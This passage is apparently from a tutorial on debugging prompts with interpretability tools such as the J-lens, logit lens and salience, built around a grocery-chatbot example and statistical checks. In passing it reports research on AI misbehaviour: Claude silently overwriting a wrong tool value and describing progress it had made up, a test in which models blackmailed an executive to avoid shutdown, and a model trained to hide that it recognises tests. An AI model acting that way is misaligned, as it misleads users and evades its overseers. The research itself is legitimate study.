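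The middle layers are usually the best ones to read with the lens. For the open model Qwen3.6-27B, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* puts the useful band at roughly 30% to 90% of the model's depth, or about layers 19 to 58 of 64. The best positions are usually punctuation marks and the end of the user's turn. The model has read a complete sentence by a full stop, and the complete request by the end of the turn. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* mentions the hypothesis that models use punctuation to store summaries of the preceding text.

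*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which the prompt gave Claude a history of choices between A and B, said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked for its next choice as a single letter. The prompt named both strategies, but at the final full stop the J-lens listed words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, which the letter alone would not have shown.

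A developer can learn less from a word's absence at the end of the turn. When Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were in the J-lens's top 25 at any comma. An instruction near the top of a long prompt may therefore drop out of the readouts well before the end, even though the model can still use attention to retrieve it from its original position. The punctuation right after an instruction is a better place to check how the model has interpreted it.

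In the grocery example, the developer reads the activations at the full stop after "order" and at the end of the turn. The readouts from the middle layers list "software", "website" and "glitch" for the first message, and "insect" and "food" for the second. This suggests the hypothesis that the model takes "bug" to mean a software fault because nothing in the prompt says that the company sells food.

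It helps to write the hypothesis down before editing anything, because readouts are easy to explain after the fact. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer for general readers, notes that when a question's hidden step is "spider", a list containing that word looks convincing because the reader already knows the answer. The reviewer of Anthropic's paper expects many false positives from the J-lens and considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

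If this hypothesis is right, adding the sentence "The company delivers groceries" should correct the answer and also help with other words that have one meaning in computing and another in the kitchen. The developer adds that sentence, changes nothing else, and collects 40 new messages about broken chips, stale cookies and squashed blackberries, along with some real complaints about the website. Rerunning only the original message would be a poor test, because the developer chose the edit to fix that message.

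Say the old prompt sorts 29 of the 40 messages correctly and the new one sorts 37. Both get the same 28 right and the same two wrong. That leaves ten messages on which they differ, and the new prompt wins nine of them. If the edit made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to favour either prompt, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 10}{2^{10}} \approx 0.02$$

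This is fairly good evidence that the edit works. It is weaker evidence that the readout was right, because the new sentence could have helped for some other reason. The one message that got worse, "Your site won't let me add cookies", now goes to food quality, so the developer may need to describe the departments more precisely.

Finally, the developer runs both prompts on the model that the company actually uses, which requires no access to its activations.

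### Ambiguous wording

In the grocery example, the readout showed which meaning the model had chosen. A readout may also show that a passage needed interpreting. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta tokens* gives a minimal pair that shows this with the Qwen tokens that mean "what does this mean". The tokens appear at the line break after "the drummer boy kept the marching column in line,", shortly before words such as "poem" and "song". When the text has the prefix "A poem:", they mostly disappear, and more words for genres take their place.

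To find out whether these tokens matter, the researchers altered the model's activations to point away from them. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the pun on "beat". After the change, it listed the egg's nutritional benefits instead. Altering the activations in random directions had little or no effect. The test was small, with two hand-picked prompts for each of three kinds of wordplay and 50 replies to each prompt. A gentler change that only removed the tokens' directions generally had no effect. The researchers suspect that the lens finds these directions only approximately, so removing them leaves part of the concept behind.

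The unaltered model understood the pun while these tokens were active. They seem to mark text that needs interpreting, whether or not the model interprets it correctly. They also appear fairly often in ordinary chat, so a developer who rewrote every passage that triggered them would waste a lot of time. They are more informative when they appear on a sentence the developer thought was clear.

Another Qwen token, meaning "most likely", often appears when a question leaves its answer open. The researchers told the model that John had run out of pencils and asked where he went for more. It listed several kinds of shop, but when they suppressed the token, it answered that John went to the stationery store. On each of the five such prompts they tried, the unaltered model gave a single answer in fewer than 12% of its replies. If a chatbot hedges too much, this token may show that the prompt lacks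 a detail that would settle the answer.

The same researchers ran an automated search for such tokens across many kinds of text, with 500 to 1,000 samples from each dataset, and found fewer than they had hoped. Most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the surrounding text. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the lens's restriction to single tokens.

### Instructions to leave something out

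Prompts often tell a model what to avoid, but the instruction itself can activate the unwanted concept. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude models to copy an unrelated passage while either thinking about a concept or ignoring it. Without such an instruction, the concept almost never reached the top of a J-lens list. It did in some trials when the models were told to ignore it, though in far fewer than when they were told to think about it. "Don't think about" worked less well than "ignore", and merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it.

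If a shop's chatbot keeps bringing up a discontinued product that its prompt tells it not to mention, an easy test is to delete that instruction, along with any other mention of the product, and see whether the chatbot brings it up less often. The result is hard to predict because the study measured what the J-lens listed while the model copied a passage. It didn't test whether forbidding a topic causes a chatbot to mention it.

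An active concept can even help a model obey an instruction not to mention it. In another of the team's tests, the model needed a concept's J-lens directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning the concept, but didn't need them there to name it. So finding the discontinued product in the middle layers doesn't show that the ban is backfiring. Stronger evidence would be if the product ranked higher for customers' questions where the ban fails than for those where it holds.

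### Properties that appear only when the question asks for them

A developer can also read too much into a word's absence from the readouts. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude the same passage after asking either for its next word or for that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, Claude answered with an adjective, "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the passage's readouts. After the part-of-speech question, such words appeared at three positions.

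The same thing happened with line lengths. When Claude had to continue a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. When asked for the line length, Claude answered 46, and the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions in the prompt.

The model may be responding to a formal letter's tone even if "formal" never appears in the readouts. If the model has to make a decision based on tone, such as sending formal complaints to a lawyer, the prompt could ask for the tone explicitly. That would probably make the tone visible in the readouts, but the developer would have to test whether it also improves the decisions, since Claude's next words fitted the passage without any such request.

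### Buried documents and false statements

Some prompts contain the right information in a place where the model uses it less reliably. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the logit lens to questions accompanied by several documents, only one of them relevant. Kongmanee counted the layers between the first layer where the correct answer ranked top and the settling layer. This gap was smaller on average when the relevant document came first or last than when it was in the middle. Accuracy was also lowest when the relevant document was in the middle, as earlier research had found.

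This could help a developer tell two kinds of failure apart. If the correct answer ranks first for a few layers and then drops, the model has probably found the right document, and rewording that document might not help much. But this is a small study, and the only model it names is GPT-2. Moving the document to the end of the prompt and rerunning it is quicker than fitting a lens.

Other prompts contain false statements. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train models to accept such statements for use in safety tests, and they wanted a measure of acceptance that didn't depend on what the models wrote. They counted how many of the J-lens's top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". They did this at layers 16 to 28 of the open model Qwen3-8B, for the positions between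 the end of the statement and the start of the user's turn. Before any extra training, each top-ten list contained an average of 0.534 such terms for false statements and 0.007 for true ones.

A developer could use the same count to check the reference material in a prompt. However, the count presumably measures conflict with what the model learned in training, so it could flag true statements and miss false ones. A price that changed last week might trigger "wrong" even though the prompt has it right, while a mistake about the company's own unreleased product might trigger nothing.

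A high count also doesn't mean that the model will reject the statement. On 80 made-up facts, Qwen3-8B without extra training went along with the fact in 30% of its responses, though it usually cited the prompt as the source. After Sutradhar and Roger trained it on documents about many other false facts, the count for new ones fell to 0.013, and the model maintained them through two rounds of challenge in 47% of conversations, up from 0.6%. The model with the lower count was therefore the one that accepted the facts more often. Within the trained model, though, a count taken while it answered didn't help predict which facts it would defend (AUROC 0.47, slightly worse than guessing).

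### Problems that the reply doesn't mention

A model may register a problem in its input and never mention it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example in which the J-lens readout from Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveals a bug in a piece of code. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, the model chose to search for recent interpretability research, and the testers sent back fabricated reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored these reports in its reply and described progress that it had made up.

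At a position inside the fabricated search results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model had classified the results as a prompt injection. A developer who saw only the reply might have suspected a broken search tool. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the example as impressive because the prompt-injection explanation wasn't obvious from the transcript. If a model ignored genuine documents for the same reason, labelling their source more clearly might help, but improving the search would not. This single transcript doesn't show how often the J-lens lists such words for genuine documents.

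Tools can cause a similar problem. In one test, a tool returned a wrong value, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it with the correct one without saying so. The J-lens listed "secret" immediately after the wrong value. A developer who checked only the final answers would have had no reason to repair the tool.

### Missing information or faulty arithmetic

Most of these examples come from researchers studying models, but in July 2026 a practitioner reported using the J-lens to debug an actual math-heavy prompt on Qwen3.6-27B. The practitioner compared the input, the readouts and the output, and sorted failures into two kinds. When the model lacked context, the readouts contained many concepts about needing information. When the readouts looked normal but the answer was wrong, the practitioner concluded that the model had understood the task and made an arithmetic error.

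The distinction would be useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. Missing information belongs in the prompt, but rewording the prompt is less likely to fix an arithmetic error. The obvious fix for that is to give the model a calculator.

The practitioner then automated the process. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the J-lens readouts and execution trace of a much smaller open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and edited that model's prompts, data and tools. When the math became too hard for the small model, the practitioner gave it a calculator. The words "calculator" and "calculation" then appeared in its readouts while it was deciding whether to use the tool.

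This account is interesting but weak evidence. The manual part covers only one prompt. For the automated part, the practitioner reports no success rate and no control, such as having Claude edit the same prompts without the readouts. Claude is a far stronger model than Qwen3.5-4B and could probably have found many of the faults from the outputs alone. It is also unsurprising that "calculator" appeared, because a calculator had just been added to the model's specification and merely mentioning a concept can activate it.

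The J-lens's arithmetic results failed to replicate on Qwen3.6-27B, which is a further problem for diagnosing arithmetic errors. If a readout looks normal, the lens may have missed the step where the model went wrong.

A prompt can contribute even to a real mistake by the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could hold two concepts at once, but had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while holding another concept. A prompt that combines a calculation with several style rules might cause similar trouble. Asking the model to write out its steps is worth trying. When the researchers deleted the strongest J-lens directions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

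### Which words mattered

Another way to debug a prompt is to ask which parts of it influenced the output. Researchers call this input salience. One common method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output's probability would change if the vector for a prompt token changed slightly:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for the prompt's $i$th token and $y$ is the output the developer wants to explain. A high score $s_i$ means the output is sensitive to that token.

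Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) is an open-source program that displays such scores as a heatmap over the prompt. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) extends it to long prompts. The extended version can combine scores by word, sentence or paragraph, because hundreds of separately coloured tokens are hard to interpret. The developer can then edit the prompt and run the analysis again on the new output.

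A worked example from Google uses a prompt for recommending dishes that includes a few sample recommendations. The user likes cheese and can't eat eggs. The model correctly describes quiche Lorraine as a tart with cheese and eggs, then generates, "You might not like it, but it's worth trying." In the *Learning Interpretability Tool*, the paragraph view shows that the first sample had the most influence, and the sentence view highlights that sample's analysis of the dish. The sample's recommendation contradicts both that analysis and the stated tastes, so the model had a bad example to imitate.

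Salience narrowed the search to one sample, but the developer still had to read it to spot the contradiction in the line after the highlighted sentence. The heatmap also can't show whether the model took "can't eat eggs" as a medical restriction or a mild dislike. A J-lens readout right after that phrase might show this, if the vocabulary has suitable words. Salience doesn't depend on the vocabulary, so it can point to a phrase that no single token could describe. The two methods work well in sequence, with salience finding the influential sentence and the J-lens suggesting how the model interpreted it.

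Computing gradients, like using a lens, requires access to the model's internals. Google's tutorial *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience* mostly uses the small open model Gemma Instruct 2B and says that LIT also supports Llama 2 and Mistral. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* describes an interface with a prompt editor at the top and the salience results below. The interface runs on a developer's own machine or in the cloud.

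### Neuronpedia and other viewers

The easiest place to start with the J-lens is Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting open models. It shows the top J-lens words for a prompt, and users can choose from model families such as Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen. They can also swap one concept for another at chosen layers and see whether the answer changes. Swaps easily overshoot in small models, so the site's developers advise selecting fewer layers for those models. In July 2026, the site offered ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

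The viewer that Anthropic's researchers use displays a table of the top word at every layer and position. Users can pin a word to see a heatmap of its rank across the table. This suits a minimal pair, because a developer can pin "software" and "insect" before looking and then compare their ranks in the two prompts.

A community tool, *Jacobian Lens Playground*, can switch between the J-lens, the logit lens and the difference between them. The two lenses can give different results. *J-Space* applied both to the small model Gemma 3 4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The playground's ranked list covers only the latest reply and the few tokens that introduce it, so it is less useful for finding a fault in the middle of a prompt.

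### When a finding doesn't carry over

A readout from an open model is only indirect evidence about a hosted one, because even models from the same family can behave very differently. In a test scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown, Sutradhar and Roger found that Qwen3.6-27B did so in 121 of 240 runs and Qwen3-8B in 1 of 400.

Findings that depend on a model's knowledge are especially unlikely to carry over to another model. A model with more recent training data may accept a statement that an older one treats as false, and a stronger model may resolve an ambiguity that a weaker one can't. The hosted service may also add instructions the developer can't see, or have the model reason in writing before it answers, which gives the model a chance to correct a misreading.

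The version of the open model that the developer inspects also matters. Gurnee and colleagues found that training a model as an assistant makes reactions such as empathy and safety concerns appear in its readouts while it is still reading the user's message. A base model lacks this training, so it is a poor substitute for a chatbot. The lens should match the version too. *Jacobian Lens Playground* hides lenses fitted on base models from its chat page, on the grounds that using them with the chat version would be invalid. That may be stricter than necessary for small changes, since Sutradhar and Roger got the same results after fine-tuning with the original lens as with a newly fitted one.

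The edited prompt is text, so the developer can try it on the hosted model. If it fixes the open model's error but not the hosted model's, the two models probably failed for different reasons, and the readout explained only the open model's error.

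## Telling a real signal from a misreading

In the fictional grocery example, the readouts for "There was a bug in my order" listed "software", which suggested that the model had taken "bug" to mean a software fault. That inference rests on four premises:

Premise 1: "Software" is in the list because of what the activation contains, not because the lens tends to list it anyway.

Premise 2: The activation contains it because of the word "bug", not because of something else in the prompt.

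Premise 3: In this list, "software" stands for the idea of a software fault.

Premise 4: The model uses that idea to choose a department.

Any of these can be false without visibly changing the readout. The word might come from the prompt's description of the website department. It might also be a word the model predicts will come up soon. Yan and colleagues found that J-lens readouts mix predictions of upcoming tokens with predictions of important concepts. Or the model might represent the idea of a software fault but choose the department on some other basis.

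### Words that come up whatever the prompt

Some lenses favour certain words at certain depths. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through four open models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In one of them, Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only 33% at the last. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer.

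The first layers favor very common words because they have little information to use. Attention has hardly begun to bring in the rest of the text, and the model stores much of its factual knowledge in the middle layers. Someone who had to guess the next word of a text they couldn't see would do best with a very common word, because the ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of Wikipedia. Gupta and colleagues argue that training leads models to the same strategy.

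The common words could also come from the lens, since it also learns to predict well and would make the same guesses. To check, the researchers trained another tuned lens with a thousand times fewer updates for the most frequent token. That token still dominated the early layers, which is some evidence against a bias in the lens. But in Anthropic's tests on a different model, the tuned lens added almost the same correction to every early activation, so at least some of the common words probably come from the lens.

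In either case, a developer who finds "the" at layer 2 has learned nothing about the prompt.

### Searching 192,000 words

Premise 2 is at risk whenever someone browses. A prompt of 300 tokens on a model with 64 layers has 64 × 300 = 19,200 cells, and the top ten tokens in each cell make 192,000 entries. Suppose that the entries were random draws from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Any given word would then turn up 1.28 times on average, and it would appear at least once with a probability of

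$$1 - e^{-1.28} \approx 0.72$$

If any of ten words would support the developer's theory, at least one would almost certainly appear somewhere. But the chance of finding one particular word in one particular cell would be only 10 in 150,000, or 1 in 15,000. A word is therefore much stronger evidence if the developer named it and its cell beforehand.

Real entries aren't random. Neighbouring cells repeat one another, which leaves fewer distinct words and so fewer chances for a false match. But those words tend to relate to the prompt, as do the words in any reasonable theory about it, which makes a false match more likely. It is hard to say whether false matches are more or less likely overall than in the random case.

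### The dead salmon

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons, and a famous example comes from brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, and it found regions that predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

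*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. The researchers took BERT, an older language model, and set all its weights at random, so it couldn't have learned anything. They then ran film reviews through it and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance.

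Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the spurious correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it reflects a real difference in wording between positive and negative reviews, some of which remains after the text passes through random layers. But that success doesn't show that the network had inferred the reviewer's opinion.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* randomized copies, then compute

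$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. When the researchers applied the test to BERT with 100 copies, probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing on the film reviews by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were distinguishable. Where the test finds no difference, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put the information in that layer. The layer may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words.

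The result doesn't transfer directly to the J-lens, which can't fit labels because it trains on none. Instead, the person reading its list of words fits an interpretation to them. A developer can adapt the formula by using other prompts in place of randomized networks. Suppose that "software" and two related words fill 14 cells for the message about the bug, and that one of 20 ordinary messages to the same company fills at least as many. Then *p* is 2/21, or about 0.095, which is weak evidence that the message's wording caused those words to appear.

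Sutradhar and Roger made a similar comparison when they counted words such as "false" and "wrong". Their baseline was a prompt that stated no fact, and the original model's count for false facts was well above the baseline count.

### Present but unused

A word can pass all of these tests and still have no effect on the answer. In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a Spanish passage that never named its language. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readouts at similar rates whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether it switched languages partway through.

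The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. Claude now called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, the replacement changed Claude's answers about the language and the author on essentially every trial, but it largely didn't affect how Claude continued the passage or whether it noticed inserted sentences.

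Such a readout could easily mislead a developer who wanted to know why a chatbot kept replying in Spanish. The word would appear in the readout and be accurate, but changing it might not change the language of the reply.

### Three ways to change an activation

Testing Premise 4 requires changing the activation and seeing what happens to the output. There are three common ways to do this.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls it the basic experimental tool for testing such explanations. In the grocery example, the developer runs the message with "beetle", which the model sorts correctly, and saves the activation at one layer and position. The developer then runs the message with "bug", replaces the activation at the same place with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer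 changes from 2 to 3, something in that activation affects the answer. It may not be the idea of software, because patching replaces the whole activation.

Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a result from the tuned lens. On multiple-choice questions, the lens suggested that Pythia-6.9B first gathers the permitted answers, A to D, and only later chooses among them. The researchers patched activations from a different task, labeling a sentence "positive" or "negative", into the multiple-choice runs. After a patch at an early layer, the model still answered with one of the four letters. After a patch at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth the lens had indicated, which is good evidence for the lens because the patching didn't rely on it.

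Ablation is more specific. It deletes one direction $v$ from the activation and leaves the rest:

$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

for a $v$ of length 1. If $h$ is (3, 0.5, 7) and $v$ is the first coordinate's direction, the result is (0, 0.5, 7). If the output changes, the model was probably using that direction, though deleting it may also have disrupted something else.

If nothing changes, the conclusion is less clear, because models often have backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. When the input is 1, deleting A has no effect, because B still makes the output 1. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters.

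A swap replaces one concept with another. Gurnee and colleagues put the J-lens directions for the two tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. They work out how much of each direction the activation contains, which gives two numbers, $c$, and exchange them:

$$h \leftarrow h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

Suppose the directions are the first two coordinates and $h$ is (3, 0.5, 7). Then $c$ is (3, 0.5), swapping its entries gives (0.5, 3), and the difference is (−2.5, 2.5). Adding this difference to the first two coordinates of $h$ gives (0.5, 3, 7). The 7 doesn't change because it belongs to neither concept. Real token directions usually overlap, so the researchers compute $c$ with a pseudoinverse, which avoids counting the shared part twice.

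One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

### Making the model say the word

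A J-lens direction tends to make the model say a certain word, so some swap tests are almost circular. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it, replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction made it answer "Rugby". This fits the idea that Claude had been thinking of soccer, but it would also happen if the swap simply pushed the word "Rugby" into the output.

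The spider example is better evidence because the model said "6" and not "ant". In another test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way across several prompts. The model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question, which it wouldn't do if the change only pushed it toward the word "China".

The swap could still be confounded, because the direction for "ant" might contain a little of the direction for "6" and so push the model toward the answer directly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that with closely related pairs such as "France" and "Paris", a model might even combine a general Frenchness with "capital city" and never identify the country as a separate step.

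To test for this, the researchers swapped the intermediate concept and the final answer separately, at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it carried part of the answer, both swaps should have started working at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier than the answer swap. The reviewer finds this persuasive, but the Qwen replication, where swapping the answer always worked better, couldn't rule out the confound.

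Long replies are harder to interpret. If a developer suppresses "fictional" and the model then behaves differently over several paragraphs, the cause may be only that the model never wrote the word and so couldn't build on it later in the reply. The reviewer therefore considers such experiments less reliable.

A random direction makes a useful control. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports 11 corrected answers in Minerva-7B after the intended change, and none after changes along a random direction or toward an unrelated token. The count of 11 may be too high, since the scoring could count an answer that was already right, or one that got worse, as a correction. But the controls produced no corrections, which suggests that the answers didn't change merely because something had disturbed the model.

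### The right answer by the wrong route

Altered activations may also be unlike anything the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. An unnatural activation could trigger a computation that never runs on ordinary text but happens to give the expected answer.

To study this danger, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to models. These stayed inactive on all the study's ordinary prompts and switched on only when an intervention pushed the model out of its usual range. Many interventions then succeeded only because of a hidden pathway. On a pronoun task, two measures of how far the altered activation lay from normal ones did worse than guessing at detecting these cases, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

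Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in models they hadn't modified. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual components working outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on a grammar task. But in that test, the researchers first excluded the genuine direction, and the method then trained another until it gave the expected answer. A J-lens swap uses fixed directions instead of training one, so the risk is probably lower.

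A swap may succeed more often when it is stronger. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. If a developer's swap fails and then succeeds at a higher strength, that success is weaker evidence.

### A test with a known hidden state

These checks test one readout at a time. Measuring how often the word lists are right in general requires many cases where we already know what the model has registered. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to keep any mention of being tested out of its written reasoning. The symbol labels the answers where the model registered a test. This label seems accurate,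 because the symbol almost vanished when the researchers told the model that it was not being evaluated.

They then tried to predict the symbol with a J-lens fitted on the original model and applied to the activations from just before the model began to reason. Each score came from the probabilities the lens gave to a fixed list of words. Anthropic's published list has two, "fictional" and "simulation". The extended list has dozens, such as "benchmark", "graded" and "audit", and its score also subtracts a score for words about real use, such as "customer". The AUROCs below measure how well each score separates prompts that drew the symbol from prompts that didn't.

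| Prompts | Published list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with test-like cues) | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers (agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The published list did little better than guessing. The extended list looks useful, but 0.717 is probably too optimistic because the researchers tried 22 ways of scoring and picked the best result using the same prompts they report. They show how much such picking can matter in their tests of probes. They put 12 irrelevant directions through the same selection of layers, and the top 5% of these reached a median AUROC of at least 0.692, higher than the best real probe's 0.661.

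Another weakness of the BBH result is that the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol on its own with an AUROC of 0.973. A readout could therefore score well by responding to the format of the question.

This result comes from one model with one training recipe, and recognising a test differs from misreading a prompt. Still, it suggests that a word list from one model may not work on another. If "fictional" and "simulation" are missing from Qwen's readouts, a developer learns almost nothing about whether Qwen represents the prompt as a test.

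### A short protocol

A developer who only wants a better prompt can skip most of these checks, because an edit that works on new messages is useful whatever the readout meant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. The checks matter when someone wants to rely on the readout itself, for instance by treating the word "software" in it as an automatic warning that the model has misread a customer. For the grocery company, the checks would go as follows.

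1. **Fix the words and places in advance.** Before opening the readouts, the developer writes down "software", "website" and "glitch", along with words that would count against the theory, such as "insect". The developer also decides to look only at the full stop and the end of the turn, in layers 19 to 58. With ten tokens per cell, that leaves 800 entries to search instead of 192,000.

2. **Run control prompts.** The developer counts the same words for at least 20 ordinary messages sent with the same instructions. If they appear just as often there, they probably come from the instructions.

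3. **Try held-out cases.** Without changing the list, the developer applies it to new messages and compares those that the model sorts wrongly with those that it sorts correctly. Adding a word at this stage means collecting another set of messages.

4. **Make a causal check.** The developer swaps "software" for "food" and sees whether the answer changes from 2 to 3, then repeats the test with a random direction of the same strength. Swapping "2" for "3" directly, at various depths, shows whether the first swap was only pushing the answer. If the random direction changes the answer just as often, the developer should drop the explanation.

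## How wrong answers form and which leave a visible trace

Once a developer has confirmed that a readout is genuine, the right fix depends on what caused the error. Deleting the school project from the hydrochloric acid prompt restores the right answer, but no rewording will help a model that learned a wrong date in training. Researchers have traced wrong answers to several causes inside models. The right answer may appear and then lose its lead, the model may compute an intermediate step too late, an irrelevant association may interfere, or the model may treat a familiar name as a known fact. The model may also have learned something false. These categories come from separate studies of different models, so they overlap, and some errors probably fit none of them.

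### The right answer appears and then loses its lead

If a prompt asks a model to sort things into vegetables, sports and animals, but its sample answers call every vegetable a sport, the model may well call "beet" a sport too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested whether a model given such a prompt favours the right label at any layer. They gave 11 models up to 40 sample classifications, either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, and used the logit lens to find the leading label after each layer.

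In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong samples. Accuracy with wrong samples then began to fall at a depth that varied between models but hardly between tasks. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, skipping every layer after the 16th raised average accuracy with wrong samples from 37.4% to 47.7%. With correct samples, skipping those layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

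Attention caused most of the damage. Each layer has several attention heads, which can draw on different earlier positions. Five heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, tended to attend to the labels of similar samples and copy them. Across 14 datasets, removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct samples and prompts with wrong ones. The researchers had selected the heads using a separate toy task, not by how well removing them worked on those datasets.

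A developer who read such a prompt with the logit lens might see the right label lead in the middle layers and then drop. But GPT-J was an unusually clear case. Skipping the late layers gained less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX. All of these models are old, and even GPT-J's better middle-layer predictions were right less than half the time. Whether the imitation is an error is also debatable, since someone who supplies 40 samples that call vegetables a sport may want the model to continue the pattern.

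*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (September 2026) looks for displaced answers in a more natural setting. For each of 25 facts, the study used five prompts that presented the same falsehood in different ways. Minerva-7B, a small model trained mostly on Italian and English text, answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those 29 cases, the true name was among the J-lens's top ten tokens somewhere between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, though it ranked first in only five.

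How the prompt presented the falsehood mattered most. When a prompt took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When a prompt stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, the model accepted it for one to four facts, depending on the wording.

The true answer appeared in the lists for 25 of the model's 29 errors, but this doesn't quite show that the model knew it. The word "France" might be enough to put "Paris" in a top-ten list. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the J-lens listed several competing painters at an early layer, so a true name at a later layer may also be just one of several candidates. A useful baseline would be how often the lists contain an equally plausible wrong name.

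The attempted repairs are better evidence. Deleting the false name's direction in these 25 cases produced the study's 11 corrected answers. Another five answers became partly correct, six didn't change, and three got worse because the model stopped giving an informative answer. Deleting the true name's direction changed 12 answers and corrected none. Two people judged the outputs without knowing which deletion had produced them, so the count of 11 avoids the errors of the study's automatic scoring.

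This is hard to use as a practical fix because someone has to know which name is false before deleting its direction, and a developer who knows that can simply correct the prompt. For falsehoods nobody has spotted, the results suggest an easier remedy: having the model check the facts a question assumes before answering it. The model rejected most of the same falsehoods when asked about them directly.

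The hydrochloric acid answer may belong in this category. If so, "chloride" should rank high in the middle layers and then fall. If it never appears, the preamble probably interfered earlier.

### An intermediate step arrives too late

To complete the phrase "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied two-step questions like this in *Hopping Too Late*, using six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They focused on failures where the model could complete each step separately but not the two together.

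They attribute this to layers running once, in a fixed order, with each able to retrieve only some facts. If a model identifies Lennon at layer 12 but the layers that could retrieve the name of Lennon's spouse come earlier, it can't go back to them.

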